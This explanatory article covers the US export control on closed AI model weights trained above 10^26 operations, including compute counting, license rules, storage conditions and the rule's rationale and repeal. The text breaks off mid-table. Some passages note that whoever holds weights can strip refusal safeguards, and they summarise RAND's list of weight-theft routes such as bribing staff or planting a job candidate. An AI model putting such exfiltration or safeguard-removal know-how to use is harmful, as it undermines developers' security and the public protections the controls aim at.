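# The US export control on closed AI model weights trained above 10^26 operations, and its repeal

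## Export controls, model weights and the counting of training operations

In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce extended its export controls from computer chips to artificial intelligence models. The Biden administration issued the new regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in its last week in office. Under this regulation, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a company that had trained an unpublished model with 10^26 or more mathematical operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) would generally need the government's permission before sending a copy abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026. The repeal was part of a longer regulation, the remote access rule. The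 law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that this regulation mainly concerns remote use of advanced chips by companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

The dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule was partly about trade and diplomacy, but also about whether the number of operations used to train a model is a sensible way to decide which models to control.

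### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, Congress authorized the president to regulate these exports, and the president acts mainly through the Commerce Department. The department works through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a list of sensitive items called the Commerce Control List.

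An exporter first asks whether the EAR apply. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover nearly everything physically in the United States and nearly everything of US origin, wherever it is. But an item that is "subject to the EAR" does not necessarily need a license, and most American goods leave the country without one.

The exporter then looks for the item on the Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. An archived BIS guide, *Commerce Control List (CCL)*, explains that the list has ten categories and that each category has the same five product groups, lettered A to E, with A for equipment, D for software and E for technology. An ECCN begins with the category number and the group letter. The entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, is therefore in the equipment group of category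 3, electronics. The entry that the AI Diffusion Rule created for model weights, 4E091, was in the technology group of category 4, computers. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is labeled EAR99, and can usually be exported without a license unless it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted buyer, or is meant for a forbidden use.

Whether a listed item needs a license depends on where it is going, who will have it and what they will do with it. An Nvidia data-center chip needs a license to go to China but not to go to a Japanese company in Japan. Exports can also be electronic. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a guide for its researchers, lists sending controlled technology or source code abroad electronically alongside shipping research samples. The regulations also cover "reexports" between foreign countries and transfers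 between users within one foreign country.

A license exception lets anyone who meets its conditions export an item without applying for the license that the rules would otherwise require. For example, in October 2023 BIS created an exception that let companies send certain less powerful chips to China after notifying the bureau.

If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a license, and officials from Commerce and other departments decide the case under a published review policy. The policy matters about as much as the license requirement itself, because it determines whether officials presume approval, presume denial or review applications case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on supply,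 security and testing. Exporters still needed a license after the change.

Foreign-made goods can fall under the same system. A product that incorporates controlled US parts becomes subject to the EAR once those parts exceed a set share of its value, 25 percent for most destinations. The foreign direct product rule can also cover an item with no American parts, if the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Practically every advanced chip factory in the world uses American tools, so the rule lets BIS control chips that are made abroad and never enter the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts that BIS applied the rule to the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2020, bringing under US control any firm that used US technology to make chips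 for Huawei. The rule now has several versions, each covering a specified product when it is bound for listed destinations, uses or buyers, so BIS can extend its reach one product at a time.

### What weights are, and why a copy matters

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. According to the AI Diffusion Rule, developers first design the model's architecture, meaning which operations happen and in what arrangement. At that stage the outputs are meaningless. Developers then train the program by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm grades its outputs and gradually adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights. The weights contain what the model has learned. They are the valuable part because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security points out, architectures and supporting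 code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train.

Model weights are also just a file. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a hand-sized drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. The copy is identical to the original. Whoever holds it can run the model, or train it further for a new purpose, without repeating the original training, and nobody can recall the copy. Chips differ in nearly all these respects. Because they can't be copied like a file, a smuggler who wants a thousand chips in China has to move all thousand.

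However, running a model also takes hardware. A two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to hold the weights in memory, and more to do useful work. Serving millions of users takes many times that. Still, this is a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of chips needed to train such a model. A stolen copy also becomes outdated, since the thief does not get the staff and methods that will produce the next version.

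A developer with a closed-weight model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells customers access over the internet. Open weights are posted for anyone to download. Export law treats the two very differently because of a long-standing rule that software and technology fall outside the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts posting on a public website as one way of doing so. Some published encryption software is still controlled, as are files posted online that are ready to be loaded into a machine tool to make the frame of a gun. BIS could presumably have tried to write a similar exception for AI models, but in January 2025 it controlled only closed weights.

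### Counting the operations

To decide which closed models were advanced enough to control, BIS used training compute, the total number of mathematical operations spent on training a model. A developer can tally this from its own records. Everyone else uses an approximation that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularized in 2020:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backward from the error to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

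Suppose, then, that a developer trains a model of one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

That model is just over the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a real model released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta published and is a little over a third of the threshold.

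In a "mixture of experts" model, a common design, only some of the parameters are used for each token, and N should count only those. If the trillion-parameter model above used 100 billion parameters per token, its training would take about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, although its weights file would be the same size. The formula also leaves out some of the computation needed to relate distant words in long texts, but the correction is usually modest. A bigger problem for outsiders is that developers of closed models seldom disclose N or D, so public figures for those models are estimates, sometimes rough ones.

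### Where 10^26 came from

The 10^26 threshold entered US policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models, under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies were to describe their training plans, who owned and held the weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the models had performed in safety tests. Until Commerce set its own technical definition, the requirement was to apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

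The figure began as a placeholder in a reporting scheme. The order gave no derivation for it, and no publicly known model had reached it at the time. A company that crossed it had to report certain information to the government but did not have to ask for permission. BIS then used the same number in the export regulations, where crossing it could mean needing a license. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and one week after the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. The revocation did not affect the export rule, so 10^26 stayed in the regulations for another 22 months.

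### Measuring chips instead of models

The controls on chips use another yardstick, total processing performance (TPP), which it is easy to confuse with training compute. TPP describes how fast a chip can work. Training compute describes how much work went into a model. The definition of TPP sits in a technical note to ECCN 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step consists of a multiplication and an addition, hence the 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on, and where a chip can handle several sizes, the highest result counts. Manufacturers' advertised speeds already count the multiplication and the addition separately, so in practice one multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length. For Nvidia's H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom of 2023 and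 2024, the *Computing Power Glossary* gives 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 is about 15,800 TPP. On 8-bit numbers the H100 runs about twice as fast, which comes to the same TPP. (Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high again for calculations that skip zeros, but the regulations ignore these.)

TPP adds up across machines, so a thousand H100s have about 15.8 million. The number of operations in a training run also depends on how long the chips run. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40 percent of peak speed is a reasonable working assumption. At that rate, 30,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic would need about 98 days to perform 10^26 operations. Half as many chips, with half the TPP, would train the same model in twice the time. A limit on TPP can therefore slow a developer down without capping the number of operations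 it eventually uses to train a model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been tightening chip controls for more than two years before it turned to models. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, cut the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those chips too in October 2023. It dropped link speed as a criterion and relied on total processing performance (TPP), with a threshold of 4,800 and lower thresholds for chips with high performance relative to their area. It also extended the license requirement to a few dozen more countries, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or parent company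 was in China or another arms-embargoed country. Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H20, to stay below the new limits. In October 2024 BIS made it easier for foreign data centers to get chips if they accepted security conditions. In December it restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on, widened the foreign direct product rule again and added 140 more Chinese and China-linked entities to its blacklist.

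All of these measures covered hardware, the equipment for making it, or the companies seeking to buy it. An American developer that had trained a model on its own chips could still send the closed weights to a data center in most of the world without a license.

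## What the January 2025 rule required

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the AI Diffusion Rule into effect on 13 January 2025 and published it two days later. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and until 15 January 2026 to meet its detailed security standards for data centers. BIS never enforced the rule, so companies did not have to meet either deadline.

The published document contains a preamble, in which BIS explains its intent, followed by amendments to the text of the EAR. Only the amendments changed the regulations, which matters because the preamble conflicts with them in several places.

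### What counted as a covered model

The new entry on the Control List, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". BIS defined a parameter as any value that a model learns in training, which includes both weights and biases (constants the network adds after multiplying inputs by weights). The definition set no minimum number of parameters, so on its face it covered even part of a weights file. It did not cover source code, training data or a description of the training method. BIS also did not carry over the lower threshold of 10^23 operations that Executive Order 14110 had set for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

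BIS wrote the 6 × N × D formula for counting operations into the regulations, with a small example. The example is a network with a single layer, in which each of I inputs connects to each of O outputs, so it has N = I × O weights. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the network has one million weights, and training takes six million operations per data point.

Developers of real models had to count every layer in this way, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". So the total included only the arithmetic that the training required, not the time that chips spent waiting for data. Operations also counted the same at any bit length. An 8-bit multiplication counted as much as a 16-bit one, whereas total processing performance (TPP), the measure for chips, gives the 16-bit one twice the weight.

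The count included both pre-training, the first long training run, and any later training, such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on a smaller and more specialized set of examples. A closed model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training would have reached the threshold after another 5 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning. Collecting and selecting the training data did not count.

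BIS added a provision for training data generated by another model. Without it, a company could have trained a very large model without exporting it, then used its output to train a smaller model that stayed below the threshold. The provision applied when more than 10 percent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model. The developer then had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the generating model was closed, the developer also had to add all the operations used to train it.

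Suppose a company trains a model of 400 billion parameters with 4 × 10^25 operations. A fifth of the training text, about 3.3 trillion tokens, comes from the company's own closed model, which has 500 billion parameters and took 7 × 10^25 operations to train. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so writing the text takes about 0.33 × 10^25. The smaller model's total is then:

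4 × 10^25 + 0.33 × 10^25 + 7 × 10^25 = 1.13 × 10^26

The smaller model is over the threshold, although its larger teacher model is not. The total would have been about 4.3 × 10^25 if the company had used an open model as the teacher. If the company had kept the generated text to 9 percent of the training, nothing would have been added to the total.

Checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) and fine-tuned variants of one model counted as a single generating model. If several closed models supplied the data, the developer added only the largest model's training run and never counted the same operation twice. In BIS's example, model A helps to train models B and C, which both help to train model D, and A's operations enter D's total once. The wording apparently also covered reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from graded attempts.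 These attempts are unpublished data from earlier versions of the same model, so the operations used to generate them would have counted once the attempts made up more than a tenth of the training.

### Open models and the moving threshold

ECCN 4E091 did not cover published weights, however large the model. The rule also did not restrict the act of publishing, as the White House noted in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet from the day the rule took effect. A developer could therefore post a model of any size for anyone to download, but needed permission to send a private copy to a company in Brazil.

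Many companies fine-tune an open model on their own data and keep the resulting model closed. If the open model was large enough, the derived model's total training could have exceeded 10^26 operations after very little extra work. BIS therefore let developers add a certain amount of training before a model derived from an open one came under control. The amendments set this allowance at 2.5 × 10^25 operations (2 × 10^25 in the preamble), or 25 percent of a reference number if that was higher. On the most natural reading, the reference number was the number of operations needed to match the best open model.

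The allowance would have helped only developers who started from an open model trained with at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations, because the entry could not apply to a derived model until its total reached 10^26. A company starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, could have added another 6 × 10^25 and stayed below the threshold without the allowance.

The same reference number could also raise the threshold for closed models. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security described this as an exclusion for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The amendments defined the exclusion by training compute. Applying it meant identifying the most capable open model by its average score on widely used benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models), then estimating how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model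 with the most efficient published methods. The control did not apply to closed models trained with fewer operations than that estimate.

If matching the best open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 could be exported anywhere without a license under this entry, even if the developer's secret techniques made it better than the open one. A closed model trained inefficiently with 4 × 10^26 would remain controlled even if the open model beat it on every test. BIS also decided that the reference number should never fall as training methods improved, so that a model once outside the control would not become controlled again.

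An exporter could determine for itself whether the exclusion applied, using BIS guidance or any published technical opinion by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise, it could ask BIS for a ruling. The exclusion probably helped no one in January 2025, because BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### The license requirement and the 18 partners

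The rule required a license to export covered weights from the United States to any destination, including Canada and Britain. It also required a license for reexports and for transfers within a foreign country.

BIS described its policy for reviewing applications in three different ways. The preamble first said that BIS would presume denial for every application. It later said that BIS would presume denial only for destinations outside a list of trusted countries, and approval for those on the list. Under the amendments, the presumption of denial applied when the end user was a company based outside the listed countries, or had an ultimate parent based outside them, wherever the weights were going.

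The amendments and the preamble lead to different results. A Brazilian company's Berlin office would face presumed denial under the amendments and presumed approval under the preamble's list of destinations. A German company's office in São Paulo would face presumed denial under the preamble, while the amendments set no presumption for it.

The German company would seldom have needed to apply for a license, however, because a new license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA, let exporters send covered weights to any company based in the United States or in one of 18 partners. No other license exception was available for covered weights. BIS chose the partners because they had safeguards against diversion and AI industries that it expected to serve shared interests. Twelve are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark,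 Norway, Sweden, Finland, Spain and Italy. The other six are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

The company could receive the weights in any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR). If it had a parent company, the ultimate parent also had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 listed countries. Several close American allies and EU members, including Poland, Portugal, Israel and Austria, were not among the 18, so a bank based in Warsaw could not use the exception even at its London branch.

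### How recipients had to store the weights

To use the exception, an exporter had to make sure that the weights would be stored in a facility that met three paragraphs of BIS's security guidelines. BIS had written the guidelines for operators of large data centers, but it applied these three paragraphs to any facility storing covered weights. In the preamble, BIS presented the storage conditions as a safeguard for places with a heightened risk of diversion. The exception itself applied the same conditions regardless of that risk, so a server room in Toronto had to meet the same standard as one in Nairobi.

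The baseline was NIST 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls, at the level federal agencies require for cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The guidelines also barred windows in server rooms and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

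The cybersecurity guidelines dealt more directly with copying. Operators had to store the weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. They had to determine how fast each interface with direct or indirect access to the weights needed to send data for its legitimate purpose, and cap it at that rate. Any interface fast enough to leak the entire model within six months had to be narrow and well defined, such as one that only accepts questions and returns answers.

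Making a two-terabyte model take six months to copy would have meant limiting the transfer rate to about 127 kilobytes per second, slower than most home internet connections. A general-purpose connection to the machine would easily exceed that, so the operator would have had to slow it drastically or replace it with something that could not send files.

Finally, the operator needed a plan for vetting everyone with access to the facility or its systems. The plan had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a blacklisted organization or for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country in Group D:5. People who had worked for ordinary companies from those countries needed extra vetting for continuing ties. The operator also had to run a program to detect threats from its own staff.

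### Foreign staff and foreign-made models

The EAR generally treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". AI laboratories employ many foreign nationals, so a worldwide license requirement with no exemptions would have forced them to seek licenses for much of their research staff.

BIS therefore exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 partners. An Indian or Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American laboratory could keep working with the weights. The exemption did not cover employees of companies based elsewhere. In the preamble, BIS had described it more broadly, as applying to anyone "employed by" a qualifying company, so temporary staff had less assurance of being exempt than the preamble suggested.

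The rule also applied to models that had never been in the United States. BIS wrote a new version of the foreign direct product rule, which already covered advanced chips made abroad. The new version treated a data center as a kind of factory, with the chips as major components and the weights as its product. Weights of a covered model trained abroad on such chips were therefore subject to the EAR, regardless of destination.

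A developer whose model came under American jurisdiction did not always need a license. A French developer could train a covered model in France and keep it there without one. It could also share the weights with a Japanese company under the same exception, and on the same storage conditions, as an American developer. However, training the weights further on other hardware would not remove them from American control. BIS specified that a covered foreign model remained covered after fine-tuning or quantization (storing each weight with less precision to shrink the file).

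### Renting computers and using models online

A company can train a model on chips rented from a cloud provider and download the weights at the end. If the provider, its data center and its customer are all in the United States, nothing leaves the country during training. The export happens later, if the customer sends the weights to a parent company abroad.

BIS addressed this situation in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists warning signs, or red flags, that should prompt an exporter to ask questions before a deal. The new red flag 28 applied to providers that rented out computing power to help train a covered model for a company based outside the United States and the 18 partners. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. The guidance did not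 forbid the rental, but a provider that ignored the warning risked liability for aiding a violation.

BIS was stricter about chips abroad. A company in a partner country that wanted to buy chips under the AIA exception had to promise not to rent them out to train covered models for companies from non-partner countries, unless BIS gave permission. The same restriction applied to validated end users, the data-center operators that BIS approved in advance to receive large numbers of chips. These operators also could not train a covered model for themselves in a non-partner country, though they could fine-tune one there using up to 25 percent of the operations of the original training.

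The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in the rule's preamble that the rule imposed no new restrictions on using finished models over the internet, whether through applications such as chatbots or through application programming interfaces (APIs). An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Validated end users could also rent out chips for running models, as opposed to training them. BIS said it would prohibit such rentals only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

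### Five hypothetical cases

A developer in San Francisco might have a closed model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations when no open model has been trained on nearly as many.

The developer wants to serve European customers from its own data center outside Dublin. Copying the covered weights to Ireland is an export, which requires a license by default. But if the data center meets the storage conditions, the AIA exception applies, because the recipient is the developer itself, an American company, and Ireland is not under an arms embargo. The developer then does not have to apply for a license. Its customers only use the API, so they need no authorization under the rule.

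Next, the developer opens a data center in Mumbai. India is not among the 18 partners, but the exception still covers the weights because it depends on where the company is based. The developer can copy the model there on the same terms as in Dublin. (Location does matter for the chips it needs in Mumbai.) If the developer gives a copy to an Indian telecom company to run on its own servers, the exception does not apply. The developer needs a license, and BIS presumes denial. The developer could still sell the telecom company access through the API.

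For example, a Delaware subsidiary of a Shanghai company might want to rent enough chips from a cloud provider in Virginia to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Red flag 28 would apply, and the provider would have to ask about the subsidiary's plans for the weights. If the subsidiary said it would use the model only in the United States, and the provider had no reason to doubt this, the weights control would allow the training. Sending the finished weights to Shanghai would require a license, with a presumption of denial. Because the subsidiary's parent is Chinese, the exemption for permanent employees would not apply, so giving a Chinese engineer on a work visa access to the weights would count as an export to China.

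Suppose a startup in Boston fine-tunes an open model, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, on private medical records. It keeps the result closed and wants to send a copy to a hospital chain in Brazil. Suppose also that matching the best open model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A quarter of that is 3 × 10^25, which replaces the fixed fine-tuning allowance of 2.5 × 10^25 because it is higher. If the fine-tuning took 10^24 operations, it is far below the allowance and the startup needs no license under this entry. If it took 4 × 10^25, the model is no longer exempt as a derivative of an open model. Its total of 1.6 × 10^26 operations also exceeds the number needed to match the best open model, so the startup needs a license, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. The startup could avoid the license requirement by publishing the weights, but then anyone in Brazil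 could download them.

In the last case, which involves no American company, a developer in Paris trains a covered model in France on Nvidia chips and agrees to install a copy at a bank in Zurich, sending the file directly from France. The weights are still subject to the EAR because the chips are. Because the bank is Swiss and Switzerland is not one of the 18 partners, the developer would have to apply to BIS for a license, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. Installing the same copy at a bank in Frankfurt would require only secure storage.

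### The limits on chips

The other half of the rule extended to every country the license requirement for the most powerful class of chips, chiefly those with a TPP of at least 4,800. Earlier controls had drawn what CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls "a simple line" around China and a few other countries. Under the new rule, BIS also decided how many chips other countries could import and on what terms.

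Buyers fell into three groups. Companies both located and headquartered in the United States or the 18 partners could buy unlimited chips under the AIA exception, once they had made the promises about renting and reselling. Buyers in China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries stayed under the existing restrictions. Buyers everywhere else, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia" (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy*, 2025), faced limits on quantity.

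The main limit was a country allocation totaling 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 through 2027. Rhodium Group converts this to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and notes that slower chips such as the H20 did not count toward it. BIS would presume approval for license applications until a country reached its allocation, and then deny them. A government could double its country's allocation, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States suitable assurances that it would protect the technology. Running in one place at 40 percent of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about two months.

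An exception called Low Processing Performance let a buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. A cluster of that size would need almost five years to perform 10^26 operations. According to the White House, orders under this limit did not count against the country allocation and made up the overwhelming majority of all chip orders.

Companies that wanted more could apply to become validated end users, which meant accepting the full set of security guidelines, regular reporting and scrutiny of their ties to China. A "national" validated end user could be based anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. It needed separate approval for each country in which it wanted to build, and in each one it had a ceiling that rose over time:

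| Period | Ceiling per company and country (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
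| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The ceilings applied to all the chips a company had installed by that date, not to each quarter's purchases. BIS set them to stay about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. They were separate from the country allocation, and several approved companies could build in the same country, each with its own ceiling.

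A "universal" validated end user had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 partners. It needed only one authorization to build data centers in most of the world, but it could place at most 25 percent of its computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and at most 7 percent in any one non-partner country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 in India, 250,000 in all non-partner countries combined, and 500,000 outside the United States.

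## The case for controlling closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the same argument for the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on chips and on model weights. It argued that the most advanced models would soon help people cause serious harm, and that a hostile government or terrorist group could get such a model either by training one, which takes a great many chips, or by taking a copy of someone else's. Limits on chips alone would not prevent them from taking a copy.

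### What BIS expected the models to do

BIS relied on other agencies for its account of the danger. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had warned in February 2024 that AI could support advanced military and intelligence work, powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The Department of Homeland Security reached a similar conclusion about such weapons that April. BIS gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could provide a novice with laboratory protocols and troubleshooting help.

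The case for the control was partly a forecast. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations had already "shown concerning capabilities", and that technical experts across the government agreed the next generation would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. It gave no supporting test results.

The AI developer Anthropic provided some evidence from its own tests in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice than earlier models on key steps toward a biological weapon and made fewer mistakes on critical tasks. It still made several critical errors, so Anthropic judged that it could give only limited help overall. The result fits the direction of BIS's forecast but doesn't show how soon a model would become dangerous.

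Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary at BIS under President Obama, said the Biden administration had decided that AI applications were "as sensitive as nuclear weapons", according to the United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). He was not endorsing that view. The Centre interprets the comparison as referring more to what the technology makes possible than to its destructive power. The Trump administration has also had security concerns about particular models. In June 2026 it put two Anthropic models under an export-control directive, which it lifted within three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

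### Why a copy of the weights matters so much

Someone trying to misuse a model over the internet has to get past the developer's safeguards, such as training that makes the model refuse to help with weapons. BIS pointed out that someone who holds the weights can remove these safeguards more easily.

An adversary would need thousands of advanced chips for several months to train equivalent weights itself, and BIS meant the chip controls to prevent that. Stealing the weight file would let it skip the training.

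The savings are large. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to protect models from theft by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for a model of that kind. At that price, the training budget would pay for at least 15.6 trillion tokens of output, about as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

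Because nobody can take back a copy of the weights, BIS considered even one diversion, for example to a terrorist organization, an extreme risk, and gave this as its reason for presuming denial of license applications. It said the presumption would ensure that every application received close scrutiny. This part of the argument is weak, because officials would also have had to examine every application under case-by-case review. The presumption mainly shifted the burden of proof to the exporter.

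### Why BIS left open models alone

BIS did not control open models, even though publishing a model for anyone to download would seem more dangerous than the theft of a single copy. It gave two reasons. First, the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because closed developers had better, secret methods. Second, BIS thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". Small research groups could study the models' safety and develop defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies could build specialized products, such as translation applications.

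Far fewer people use a closed model's weights than an open model's. BIS listed the developer, companies that negotiate with it for access, and anyone who steals the weights. Restricting copies of a closed model would therefore do the public little harm, especially since customers abroad could still use the model online.

This reasoning holds only while closed models are well ahead of open ones. BIS acknowledged this when it exempted closed models that were no better than the best open model, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. It also said the government would keep monitoring the risks of open models and consider how to respond if those risks grew.

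### Why the license requirement was worldwide

BIS required licenses for weights going to any country, not just China and other arms-embargoed countries. It argued that any copy outside the United States increased the risk of theft or diversion, even in an allied country with strong export controls.

The evidence for the control came from chip exports, where Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries that required no license. Anthropic described the same pattern in its comment, citing a case in Singapore in which prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers. Because one diverted model can be copied any number of times, a gap in one country would weaken a control on weights far more than a control on chips.

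A worldwide license requirement also gave BIS leverage, because it could waive the requirement for companies from trusted countries if they stored the weights securely. BIS wanted those companies to have access because it expected American developers to need copies of the weights abroad to serve foreign customers well. It also accepted that foreign companies might find beneficial uses that American ones would not.

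According to the United States Studies Centre, supporters of the rule also feared that developers would move the training of future models to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have plenty of capital and energy. The first copy of a model trained there would already be abroad.

### Using the delay

BIS wanted a staged release, in which trusted companies would get the most advanced weights first and others would get them later. It did not expect to keep any model out of foreign countries forever, but the delay would give the government and developers time to gain a "fuller understanding of the risks posed by each generation" and work on ways to reduce them.

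Suppose a developer finishes a closed model in January, and an open model matches it in October. The rule exempted closed models no better than the best open one, so the control on the closed model would end then. Researchers would have had nine months to find out whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, and to prepare defenses.

The weights control did not require anyone to use the time this way. BIS did not make developers test their models or share the results with the government. The reporting scheme in Executive Order 14110 was supposed to provide that information. Once President Trump revoked the order, the case for delay depended on research that companies and government agencies chose to do.

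### Who supported the weights control in 2025

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so the weights control could have restricted its business. It still said in its comment of 29 April 2025 that it "strongly supports" the rule, and it urged the Trump administration to keep the rule in force while considering any changes.

Nearly all of the comment is about chips. Anthropic argued that access to computing power was the main constraint on Chinese developers, and that a delay would give Chinese firms more time to stockpile chips. Its three main recommendations were to let countries with good security obtain more chips, to lower the limit of about 1,700 H100s that buyers could import without a license, and to give BIS more money for enforcement. It asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" in a single clause, and did not say which weights or defend the threshold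 of 10^26 operations. The next day Anthropic published a summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), which mentions weights only in describing what the rule covered.

Think tanks took more qualified positions. In its response to the rule, the Center for a New American Security advised the government to balance restrictions with efforts to promote American computing power and AI to allies (CNAS 2025). The United States Studies Centre reports that RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace were among those proposing a revised rule. The proposals it lists include a longer list of preferred countries, a clear way for other countries to join it, and a lower limit on license-free chip exports. These would have changed how BIS treated countries and chips, so they show little about how much support the weights control had.

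### RAND's security levels and the storage conditions

The storage conditions closely resemble measures that RAND recommended in 2024, although BIS did not mention RAND in its security guidelines. For its study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at leading AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, such as guessing passwords, bribing employees, planting a job candidate and breaking in with weapons. It also noted that a $180 USB cable could give an attacker full remote control of a device.

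RAND then defined five security levels (SLs), each meant to withstand a more capable attacker and each including the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
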